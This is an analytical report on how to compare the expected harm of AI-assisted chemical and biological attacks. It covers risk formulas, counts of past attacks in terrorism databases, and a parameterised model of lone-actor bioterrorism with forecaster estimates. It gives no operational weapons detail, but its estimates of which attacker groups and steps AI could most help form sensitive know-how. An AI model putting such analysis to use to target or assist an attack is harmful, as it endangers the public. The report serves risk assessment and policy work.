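# Comparing the expected harm of chemical and biological attacks aided by AI: frequency against severity

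## What is being compared, and why the measure matters

A chemical attack uses a toxic substance to kill or injure people. A biological attack uses a disease-causing organism or a toxin, which is a poison of the kind living things produce. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now answer expert questions in chemistry and biology. AI companies and governments therefore have to judge how much these models might help an attacker and which kind of attack deserves more attention. Their judgement depends partly on facts about weapons and attackers, and partly on how they add up harm.

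The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, the organisation it set up, defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Whether such a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, so a factory may hold it for industry or medicine, in types and amounts that suit that use. Almost any disease-causing organism or toxin can be used in a biological weapon, and the resulting disease could cross borders, according to *Biological weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

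Wind or water may carry a chemical a long way, but there is never more of it than the attacker released. Pathogens multiply inside the people they infect, and some pass from one person to the next, so a small release can grow into an epidemic. Fears of millions of deaths are about these contagious pathogens. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) also distinguishes biological threats, which can amplify themselves, from chemical ones, which cannot. But some biological agents are toxins. *Biological Agents*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), distinguishes infection from intoxication, and toxins, which only intoxicate, spread no further than chemicals do.

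Analysts usually consider chemical attacks easier than biological ones because starting materials and instructions are widely available, as the US National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) explains. However, the same study rates the technical barriers to some chemical agents as extremely high.

Chemical attacks have historically been more common than biological ones, although terrorism of either kind is very rare. The outcomes vary widely. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Deliberate events* (2024) covers both the poisoning of a single person and the start of a large epidemic.

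### Frequency, severity and expected harm

Much of the vocabulary for comparing such different dangers comes from engineering, particularly nuclear reactor safety analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the full list of possible scenarios, each with a description, a probability and a measure of damage. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question about the time horizon, which matters because an event that is very unlikely this year may be fairly likely within a century.

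With a horizon of one year, the second and third questions give frequency and severity. Frequency is the number of attacks per year or, if attacks happen less than once a year, the probability of one in a given year. Severity is the harm that one attack does. This report uses deaths as the main unit of severity, which leaves out harms such as injuries, fear and economic loss but allows a single scale.

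Expected harm combines the two. It is the average harm per year, and the formula is a sum:

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Each h is the number of deaths in one possible outcome for the year, and each p is the yearly probability of that outcome. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum would count some deaths twice. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, points out that the unit of the result follows from the units of its parts, so a probability per year times a number of deaths gives deaths per year. For attacks that happen several times a year, a shortcut is to multiply the frequency by the average severity.

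Two hypothetical hazards show what the formula captures and what it leaves out. Hazard A occurs 10 times a year and kills 10 people each time. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would kill 1,000,000 people at once.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per attack | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks per year, on average | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
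| Chance of a year with no deaths | 0% | 99.99% |
| Deaths over a century | 10,000 | 99% chance of none, 1% chance of a million or more |

Both average 100 deaths a year, but B kills nobody in almost every year, and most people would live their whole lives under it without it killing anyone. An official planning hospitals, insurance or a police force would treat them as different problems.

The difference lies in the tail, the rare, most severe outcomes in a distribution of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve shows this by giving, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The probability of 1,000 or more deaths in a year is zero for hazard A and 1 in 10,000 for hazard B. Ranking the two by their rare worst outcomes, which one can call tail-focused accounting, therefore puts B first. B would stay first even if A struck 50 times a year, making its expected harm five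 times as great, because 500 deaths a year is still below 1,000.

Kaplan and Garrick themselves objected to reducing risk to probability times consequence, because doing so equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all." They wanted to keep the whole curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk because it doesn't serve risk-averse decision makers, who give extra weight to the extremes. She adds that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly. Expected value can still be useful, since curves alone don't determine which of two dangers to work on first. When the curves cross, as those of A and B do, someone has to decide how much weight to give each part of them.

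A second difficulty with B concerns knowledge more than values. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for something one could in principle measure by repeated trials, and used "probability" for a degree of belief. They connected the two using a lottery. Giving B a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 means being as confident that it will happen this year as that a blindfolded draw from 10,000 numbered coupons will produce one particular number.

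A few years of counting would settle the rate of hazard A but would hardly help with B. Suppose B's true yearly probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The chance of a century without an attack would still be about 90%, against 99% at the lower probability, so observing such a century would do little to tell the two apart. Yet the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year at the higher probability and 100 at the lower. The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a residual category for scenarios nobody has thought of and giving it a probability like any other entry. Where severities run into the millions, even a small probability for that category can dominate the total expected harm.

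### The question

Does ranking by expected harm bring chemical risk closer to biological risk than ranking by the tail does?

The ratio between two expected harms is the ratio of their severities multiplied by the ratio of their frequencies. If hazard B is 100,000 times as severe as hazard A but also 100,000 times as rare, their expected harms are equal. If chemical attacks are milder and more common than biological ones, the gap in expected harm is smaller than the gap in severity, and chemical attacks may even have the higher expected harm.

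How far it narrows is an empirical question that the invented numbers cannot settle. If hazard B has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, its expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times that of A, and B ranks first on both measures. Expected harm includes all of the million deaths, weighted by the chance that they occur, so a person who cares only about expected harm can still put pandemics first, provided that their probability is not too small. The two measures rank the hazards differently only within a certain range of probabilities, and a large part of the work is to find out whether the real risks fall inside it.

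The answer has practical consequences because AI developers test and block some capabilities before others. Testing what a model can do and building filters to stop it from answering certain requests both take specialists and time, and a filter that is too broad also turns away students and working chemists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, ties protective measures to capability thresholds. One threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons. According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as having that ability. Because the threshold covers both kinds of weapon, developers still have to choose which tests to write first and which questions to block, and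 Anthropic has put biological threats with pandemic potential first. If the two risks turned out to be close in expected harm, the case for testing and blocking chemical help at about the same time would be much stronger. Under a measure that focuses on the rare, most severe attacks, the chemical work could wait.

### Total, added and preventable harm

People who compare the harm of chemical and biological attacks often measure different things. One may count all the deaths these attacks cause, another only the deaths that AI adds, and a third the deaths that a particular safeguard would avert. Which kind of attack ranks as more harmful may depend on the measure used.

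Total harm, the simplest measure, is the expected harm from all attacks of one kind, chemical or biological, whether or not the attacker used AI. A high total is a good reason to spend money on detectors, hospitals and police work, but it does not show that AI is part of the problem.

Measuring added harm requires a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a study of AI models that anyone can download, recommends establishing the risk that exists without the models and the existing defences against it before looking for evidence of an increase. Walsh turns this into a calculation. He pairs each scenario with a version in which the attacker also has AI. If the original has probability p and consequence h, and the AI version has p′ and h′, then the marginal harm, meaning the harm that AI adds, is the sum of p′h′ − ph over all the pairs. AI can raise marginal harm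 by increasing either probability or consequence, as long as the other does not fall enough to offset the increase. Walsh warns that the two are not independent, because a choice that makes an attack deadlier may also make it harder to carry out or bring a stronger public health response.

Marginal harm differs from uplift, which is how much more capable an attacker is with an AI system than with other available tools. Researchers can measure uplift, at least roughly, in an experiment. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which one group drafted plans with the internet alone, another used the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards, and specialists graded the results. The gap between the groups' scores measures uplift in planning. To estimate deaths from that gap, an analyst also has to know how many people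 would attempt an attack, how many would get through all the remaining steps, and what would happen if they did.

Walsh treats an attack as a chain of five steps and multiplies their probabilities of success. If each step had an even chance, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time, and an AI system that made one step certain would double that to about 6%. But if another step were nearly impossible, the same help would barely change the overall chance of success. Large uplift can therefore cause little marginal harm, while small uplift can cause a lot if many people are already trying and falling just short.

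Preventable harm is usually even smaller than added harm, because no safeguard catches everything. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero. An attacker may also turn to another AI model if the first refuses to help. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that the overall danger depends on what several developers do, and that one company alone cannot secure the whole industry.

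The invented hazards can show how the ranking changes. Suppose AI raises the number of A attacks from 10 to 14 a year, and the yearly probability of B from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. A developer puts a safeguard on its own model. The safeguard averts only a tenth of the added harm from A, because help with A is easy to find elsewhere, but it averts half of the added harm from B, because help with B is scarcer.

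| Expected deaths per year | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with AI | 140 | 120 |
| Added by AI | 40 | 20 |
| Prevented by the safeguard | 4 | 10 |

Hazard A ranks higher on the first two lines, but the safeguard does more good against Hazard B. Different assumptions would give a different order. The developer can act only on the last line, which depends on what else an attacker could use. The developer cannot learn that from the record of past attacks or from a test of the model alone.

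Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk its systems add beyond what other developers' systems already pose. It uses "absolute risk" to mean the level that would result if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can be low even when AI as a whole adds a great deal of harm, because its competitors' models offer the same help.

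## Counting past attacks

To estimate how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, researchers can first count past attacks and divide by the number of years. They often start from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a list of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains it from public sources, mainly news reports.

### Rates from the Global Terrorism Database

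*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) lists 390 incidents in the database from 1970 to 2018, less than 0.3% of all terrorist attacks. The count leaves out ambiguous cases, and the database does not cover terrorism by states. Of the 390 incidents, 347 were chemical and 31 biological, an average of about 7 and 0.6 a year over the 49 years. The other 12 involved radioactive material and injured nobody.

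| | Chemical, total | Chemical, per year | Biological, total | Biological, per year | Ratio of chemical to biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 347 | 7.1 | 31 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Deaths | 921 | 19 | 9 | 0.2 | 102 |
| Injuries | 13,361 | 273 | 806 | 16 | 17 |

Recorded chemical attacks killed about 100 times as many people as recorded biological attacks. They were 11 times as frequent and, on average, about 9 times as deadly, killing 2.7 people per attack compared with 0.3.

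The biological attacks were so mild largely because of the agents used. Anthrax was the confirmed or suspected agent in 20 of the 31 attacks, and the toxins ricin and botulinum account for four more. None of these normally passes from person to person, so at least 24 of the attacks had almost no chance of starting an epidemic, however well they were carried out. The biological rates in the table therefore mostly reflect attacks with agents that are not contagious.

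The 49-year period has only 48 years of data because START leaves out 1993. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), the records for that year went missing before START assembled the database, and a later search found sources for only 15% of the year's estimated attacks. Dividing by 48 raises the chemical rate from 7.1 to 7.2 attacks a year, which is too small a change to matter here.

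### Plots, failed attempts and criminals

The GTD does not cover plots that stopped short of an attack. For those, researchers use the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. It includes plots, attempts to acquire an agent, and actual or attempted use. It also includes what Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman (2016), in *From Factors to Actors*, call proto-plots, such as the discovery of a chemical weapons manual with no sign of a plan to use it.

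Ackerman and Jacome (2018) report in *WMD Terrorism* that 400 of the 517 events (77%) involved chemicals and 107 (21%) involved biological agents. Some events involved more than one kind of agent and count under each.

START has since turned POICN into an online database that it keeps up to date, as its *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* explains. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes the current version, which has 593 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2024. It also describes a new, separate database of 71 criminal events, most of them from 2014 to 2023.

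| Data | Events | Chemical share | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTD, terrorist attacks, 1970–2018 | 390 | 89% | 8% |
| POICN, plots and attacks, 1990–2017 | 517 | 77% | 21% |
| START 2025, ideological, plots and attacks | 593 | 77% | 22% |
| START 2025, ideological, attacks only | 284 | 84% | 10% |
| START 2025, criminal, plots and attacks | 71 | 62% | 41% |
| START 2025, criminal, attacks only | 48 | 81% | 19% |

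Chemicals lead in every row, but the biological share roughly halves once the count includes only attacks and attempted attacks. By Binder's percentages, about 456 ideological events involved chemicals, and about half of those (237) were attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 events involved biological agents, and roughly a fifth of those (28) were attacks or attempts. People have shown more interest in biological weapons than the attack record suggests, but they have usually got less far with them than with chemicals.

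START's count of ideological attacks averages 6.8 chemical and 0.8 biological a year over 35 years, close to the GTD's 7.1 and 0.6. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though START runs both databases and draws on similar public sources for each.

### Choices that change the count

Counting plots as well as attacks can nearly double a total. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) reports 88 events in the United States up to 2013. Of these, 47 were attacks, six involved someone who had an agent but did not use it, and 35 were plots or failed attempts to get one. The 47 attacks are the right count for estimating yearly harm, because a plot that is never carried out kills nobody. The other 41 events are useful for judging how many people might attack if it became easier.

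The standard of proof affects the count about as much. POICN's staff grade each event by its sources. The highest grade requires three independent sources, or two with competing biases, and events with a single source get the lowest. Breiger and colleagues report that only just over half of the events reached the highest grade, so a strict analyst could exclude nearly half of the database. The total also changes as staff revise old entries. It was 534 when Breiger and colleagues described the database and 517 three years later, although the later version covered two more years.

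The GTD and POICN mostly leave out people who poison others out of greed or a grudge, and some of these poisoners have been deadlier than most terrorists. START keeps a third database that covers individual attackers and goes back to 1932. Binder found 12 individuals in it whose plots killed five or more people. They killed 203 people in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education.

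There is a good case for including criminal attacks when the question is about AI. Individuals were behind 87% of the events in the criminal database, and a person with no group and little training plausibly has more to gain from a chatbot than an organisation with its own chemists. The 48 criminal attacks, most of them from a single decade, would add roughly four chemical attacks and one toxin attack a year to the rates above. The 71 criminal events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Both numbers are probably too low. Binder describes the database as a prototype, and 62% of its events took place in the United States, probably because American court records are easier to obtain than most.

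Attacks by governments would change the chemical count far more. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, found at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, nearly as many as Tin and colleagues found by terrorists worldwide in half a century. GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019) attributes about 98% of the Syrian attacks to the Assad government and the rest to Islamic State. GPPi's *The Scale and Logic of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2020) found that chemical weapons caused only a tiny minority of the war's deaths. An estimate of the total harm from chemical weapons should include these attacks, but an estimate of the harm that AI adds can probably leave them out, since a government with a weapons programme has little need for a chatbot's help.

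Toxins are hard to classify because they come from living things but act like chemicals. Tin and colleagues classify ricin as a biological agent. Vakkalanka, Parker Cote and colleagues (2015), in *Chemical and Biological Terrorist Attacks Identified through the Global Terrorism Database*, classify it as chemical but botulinum toxin as biological. In a companion study of the 347 chemical attacks, Tin, Pepper and colleagues wrongly give ricin as an example of a nerve agent.

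Whether toxins are counted as chemical or biological hardly matters in the GTD, where ricin accounts for only three attacks. It matters a great deal in START's data, where toxins account for 51% of the ideological biological events and all of the criminal ones. Counting them as chemical would cut the biological share of ideological events from 22% to about 11%, and of criminal events from 41% to zero. START's ideological data would then contain no biological attack or attempted attack since 2011. If the purpose is to compare chemical attacks with possible epidemics, toxins should be counted as chemical, since they are not contagious.

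The chemical category is also broad. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) reports 154 GTD attacks with a specific named agent, 21% of which involved tear gas. Caustic substances such as acids made up a quarter of the attacks with a known route of exposure. A typical case in POICN is a 2008 acid attack on schoolgirls near Kandahar that blinded two of them. Such attacks do terrible harm, but they need no technical help. Nerve agents, which are much closer to what AI developers worry about, fell from 9.3% of attacks before September 11, 2001 to 1.2% afterwards. The figure of 7.1 chemical attacks a year therefore greatly overstates the rate of attacks with sophisticated chemical weapons.

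Some deaths in chemical attacks have causes other than the chemical. START's codebook classifies a chemical weapon as "chemical" even if a bomb delivers it, and DeLuca and colleagues found explosives in 21% of chemical attacks. In *Global Characteristics of Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Poison Use in Terrorist Attacks*, Aydin (2020) combined the GTD with a RAND Corporation database and counted 446 events and 4,093 deaths. That is over four times the death toll in Tin and colleagues' study, from only 14% more events. A third of Aydin's events involved a means of harm besides poison, and he could confirm that poisoning occurred in fewer than half, so many of the 4,093 may have died of something else. Binder counts only deaths known to come from the agents themselves and gets 546 in 35 years, or about 16 a year. He adds that the true number is probably higher, because there isn't enough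 published information on 28 of the attacks to say how many people died.

Including injuries narrows the gap between the two kinds of attack. The chemical record is 102 times worse by deaths but only 17 times worse by injuries. Any combined measure falls between these ratios, depending on how many injuries count as one death. If 100 injuries equal one death, the chemical total is equivalent to about 1,055 deaths and the biological total to 17, a ratio of 62. If 10 injuries equal one death, the ratio is 25. Neither exchange rate is easy to defend, because the databases count sore eyes and permanent blindness as one injury each.

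No reasonable combination of these choices makes the biological record worse than the chemical one, but the choices change the size of the gap and can change the yearly toll severalfold.

### A few large events

Most attacks in the data killed nobody, so averages of two or three deaths per attack do not describe a typical attack. Of the 284 ideological attacks in START's data, 65 are known to have caused deaths from the agent, fewer than a quarter.

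A few events account for much of the total. Tin, Pepper and colleagues trace 200 of the 921 chemical deaths to the mass killing of a cult's followers in Uganda in March 2000. What happened there is still unclear, and the victims died in a church fire as well as from poison. Without that case, the chemical toll falls from 19 to 15 deaths a year. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,500 of the 13,361 chemical injuries, or 41%. Without it, chemical attacks injured 10 times as many people as biological attacks, instead of 17 times as many.

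The death count also depends on the end date. Vakkalanka and colleagues stopped at 2012 and counted 416 deaths from chemical and biological attacks, about nine of them biological. The Ugandan killings made up 48% of that total. Tin and colleagues went on to 2018 and found more than twice as many chemical deaths. The two teams may have used different rules, so the comparison is rough, but the last six years of the record seem to include more deaths than the first 43.

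Frequency is just as uneven, because one group or person often carries out a series of attacks. Binder links the main peaks in his data to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. For biological attacks, Ciottone, Sabeti and Tin (2022) found that anthrax was the most common agent and that a single suspected perpetrator in the United States was behind the vast majority of the anthrax attacks. If the GTD's 31 biological attacks had been independent, the count would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 to 0.9 attacks a year. Many of them depended on one person's decisions, so the real range is wider.

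This clustering also makes it hard to say whether attacks are becoming more common. DeLuca and colleagues found that chemical attacks in the GTD rose from 6 a year before 2011 to 24.9 a year between 2011 and 2017. START warns that any change around January 2012 may be partly due to a change in how its staff collect data. Part of the rise was probably real, since Binder's data show a peak in the same period, but it did not last. In his data, 2017 was the last year with more than 10 ideological events of any kind, plots included, and every attack since 2021 has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. The long-run average of 7.1 chemical attacks a year is far below the rate of the mid-2010s and probably above the current one, at least for ideological attackers.

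The biological toll is even more sensitive to a single attack, because it is so small. One more biological attack in those 49 years, killing 912 people, would have made the two death totals equal.

### What the count cannot show

Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence that a terrorist or other non-state attacker had ever caused mass casualties with a contagious agent. If such an attack has the same probability p every year, the chance of going 49 years without one is (1 − p)⁴⁹. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so by the usual statistical standard, 49 years without an attack rules out only probabilities above roughly 6% a year. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on an event's yearly probability at about 3/n after n years without one.

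A limit of 6% is very loose, since it allows for an attack about every 17 years. If each one killed a million people, the expected harm would be 60,000 deaths a year, about 3,000 times the chemical toll in the GTD. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true probability could be thousands of times lower. The count of 0.2 biological deaths a year is a fair summary of past attacks but almost no guide to the expected harm, because most of that harm may come from events too rare to appear in such a short record.

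The same limit applies to chemical attacks worse than any on the list. Ackerman and Jacome mention that the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, may have been sabotage, though they note that this is in doubt. If it was an attack, the chemical toll since 1970 is several times higher than the GTD figure. Still, because chemicals do not multiply, the chemical record is probably missing less than the biological one.

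Even a much longer record would describe attackers working under the conditions of their time. Binder concludes that attackers of this kind have generally lacked chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon among them and limited to criminal insiders. Ackerman and Jacome similarly write that an attacker using biological weapons faces technical obstacles at every stage from acquisition to delivery. Aum Shinrikyo tried several biological agents in the early 1990s and failed with all of them. Attacks may thus have been rare more because they were difficult than because attackers lacked interest, and Ackerman and Jacome warn that new technology could change the threat dramatically. If AI made the difficult steps easier, some plots that would once have stalled might succeed. About 100 of the biological events in START's ideological data never reached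 an attempted attack, so they add nothing to a count of past deaths.

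## Estimating the chance and toll of an AI-assisted epidemic

Researchers know of no terrorist who has caused an epidemic, so they cannot estimate the frequency of such attacks by counting past ones. They can instead divide an attack into stages, estimate each one, and multiply the estimates. Righetti (2025), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, took this approach in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to turn the results of AI capability tests into an estimate of deaths per year.

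Righetti's model covers only attacks in which a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people, makes and releases a known virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An attack counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out governments, larger groups and agents that are not contagious, so he suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

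### The six parameters

The model is a product of six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
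- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four give the frequency of attacks, the fifth turns that into the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth is the severity.

Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives his central values. The number after an arrow is his estimate for a future in which AI systems can coach attackers. The last row is the product of the others.

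| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

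Without AI coaching, the three groups together have about a 0.8% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%. Biology PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of this baseline risk.

The evidence is best for the number of people. Righetti extrapolated from American statistics on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. Even so, his range for biology PhDs runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

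The chance of success in the laboratory is much more disputed. Twelve experts in an earlier study put it at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. Survey answers that Righetti used implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. They also implied that 85% of the successes among STEM graduates would come from people who kept going for at least six months. But he estimated from past plots and other evidence that, of the attackers who put in one month of effort, only about a third would last three months and 8% a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to speed novices up enough to help the majority who give up sooner.

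To estimate how often plotters overcome practical obstacles, Righetti used START's database of plots, in which about 20% of attempts to get a biological weapon succeeded. He raised this rate because someone who can do the laboratory work is probably better than average at the rest. The adjusted rate for novices is 50% in his text, but his tables have 26% in some places and 33% in others. Using 26% comes close to reproducing his headline probabilities. With 50%, the yearly probability of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 2% instead of 1%.

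The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Righetti counted about two people with STEM degrees in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. That suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. Americans have tried to assassinate their president about ten times as often, relative to population. Righetti settled on 0.03 per million, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss many would-be attackers. Some experts told him that more than 10 people a year in the United States intend to use the toxin ricin, over 30 times the recorded rate.

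The 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic combines three judgements: a 40% chance that some known virus could cause one today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that the virus then causes an epidemic. These multiply to 16%, not 20%. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts for this estimate and withheld some details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Survey respondents split into two groups over whether any suitable virus is known.

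He could estimate the death toll from the plentiful data on natural epidemics. That estimate could be too high, because an attacker might choose a virus that is easy to make over one that is especially deadly, or too low, because an attacker would be trying to do harm.

### What AI changes in the model

Righetti defined the AI scenario by test results, so that a company could tell when its model had reached it. The first threshold, "AI Lab Coach", requires a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. The second, "AI Ops Coach", requires that AI help STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5.

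If AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The other results are below, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly probability of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI coaching in the laboratory and in operations | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
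| The same, plus help with virus discovery | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) | 50,000 (3,000 to 984,000) |

The extra 12,000 deaths a year in the second row are the model's estimate of marginal harm. Righetti values them at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life.

AI coaching also changes who the likely attackers are. With it, STEM graduates account for about 60% of the risk and biology PhDs for a fifth. Even a modest success rate gives STEM graduates the larger share because they outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one.

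Besides better laboratory work by novices, Righetti assumed that biology PhDs would become twice as likely to succeed and that twice as many people in the other two groups would try, since better odds make an attempt more attractive. By the values in the first table, the yearly probability would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1% if the same share tried as before, so nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motivation. Righetti left the rate for practical obstacles unchanged, expecting that the newly capable attackers would be less able on average and that this would cancel out the benefit of help with planning.

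The third row of results adds another threshold, which is met when a team of experts produces a virus design that a panel judges likely to spread as COVID-19 did. This barely changes the yearly probability. Most of the additional deaths arise because Righetti raised the toll per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

### Why the headline is a median

Multiplying the AI scenario's central probability, 1.05%, by its central toll, 2.5 million deaths, gives about 26,000 deaths a year. Righetti reports 14,000. The figures differ because the central probability and the central toll are different kinds of average.

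Righetti entered each parameter as a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each of the six ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure of 14,000 is the median result, and the 1.05% is also a median, but the 2.5 million is what he calls a "range mean", taken over tolls from 100,000 to 10 million. If tolls are skewed, with many moderate epidemics and a few enormous ones, the mean is well above the median. For this range the median toll would be about 1 million, and 1.05% of that is 10,500, which is much closer to 14,000. The baseline has the same kind of gap, since 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 but the headline figure is 2,000.

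Righetti calls his results expected deaths, but they are medians, and expected harm is a mean. His published ranges allow a rough conversion because he used mostly log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The mean of such a distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread and equals ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29. For both the baseline and the AI coaching scenario, σ is about 1.7, so the mean is about four times the median.

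That puts expected harm at about 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline, nearly 60,000 with AI coaching, and about 200,000 with virus discovery. These conversions are sensitive to the shape of the tail, so they are reliable only as rough estimates. Still, comparing Righetti's 14,000 with the average toll of another danger would understate the epidemic risk about fourfold.

### What other forecasters thought

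Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was 2,000 deaths a year for the baseline (100 to 68,000) and 8,000 with AI coaching (550 to 250,000). They put the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI coaching.

Among the experts alone, the median estimate of deaths rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000, even though their median probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is possible because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median death estimate. It also shows that a difference between two group medians is weak evidence when each median comes from only six people.

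The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks. They had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards his. The agreement is also only between medians, and some individuals' 90% ranges did not overlap.

A larger survey avoided the first problem, because its participants had not seen Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 strong generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

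These numbers are close to Righetti's, but the questions differ. "Human-caused" is a broader category than attacks by lone individuals, so the survey's baseline should be higher than his, and it is about twice as high. The different death thresholds make little difference, since about 95% of the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people. The two estimates are not independent, because Righetti used answers from this survey to help set several of his parameters.

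The survey gives a probability but no death toll, so it supports only a minimum estimate of expected harm. If an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is at least 300 deaths a year on average. At 1.5%, the minimum is 1,500. How far the true figure exceeds the minimum depends on how many people the worst epidemics could kill.

### How the worst epidemics drive the average

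Most epidemics are relatively small, but a few kill tens of millions of people. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million.

They argued that the tail follows a power law. If X is the death toll of an epidemic, then for large values of x:

P(X ≥ x) ≈ C × x^(−1/ξ)

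C is a constant, and ξ (xi) measures how heavy the tail is. The mean is finite only if ξ is less than 1. When ξ is 1, an epidemic with ten times the deaths is a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the mean. If size has no limit, there are infinitely many such increases and the mean is infinite. When ξ is above 1, each increase adds more than the one before.

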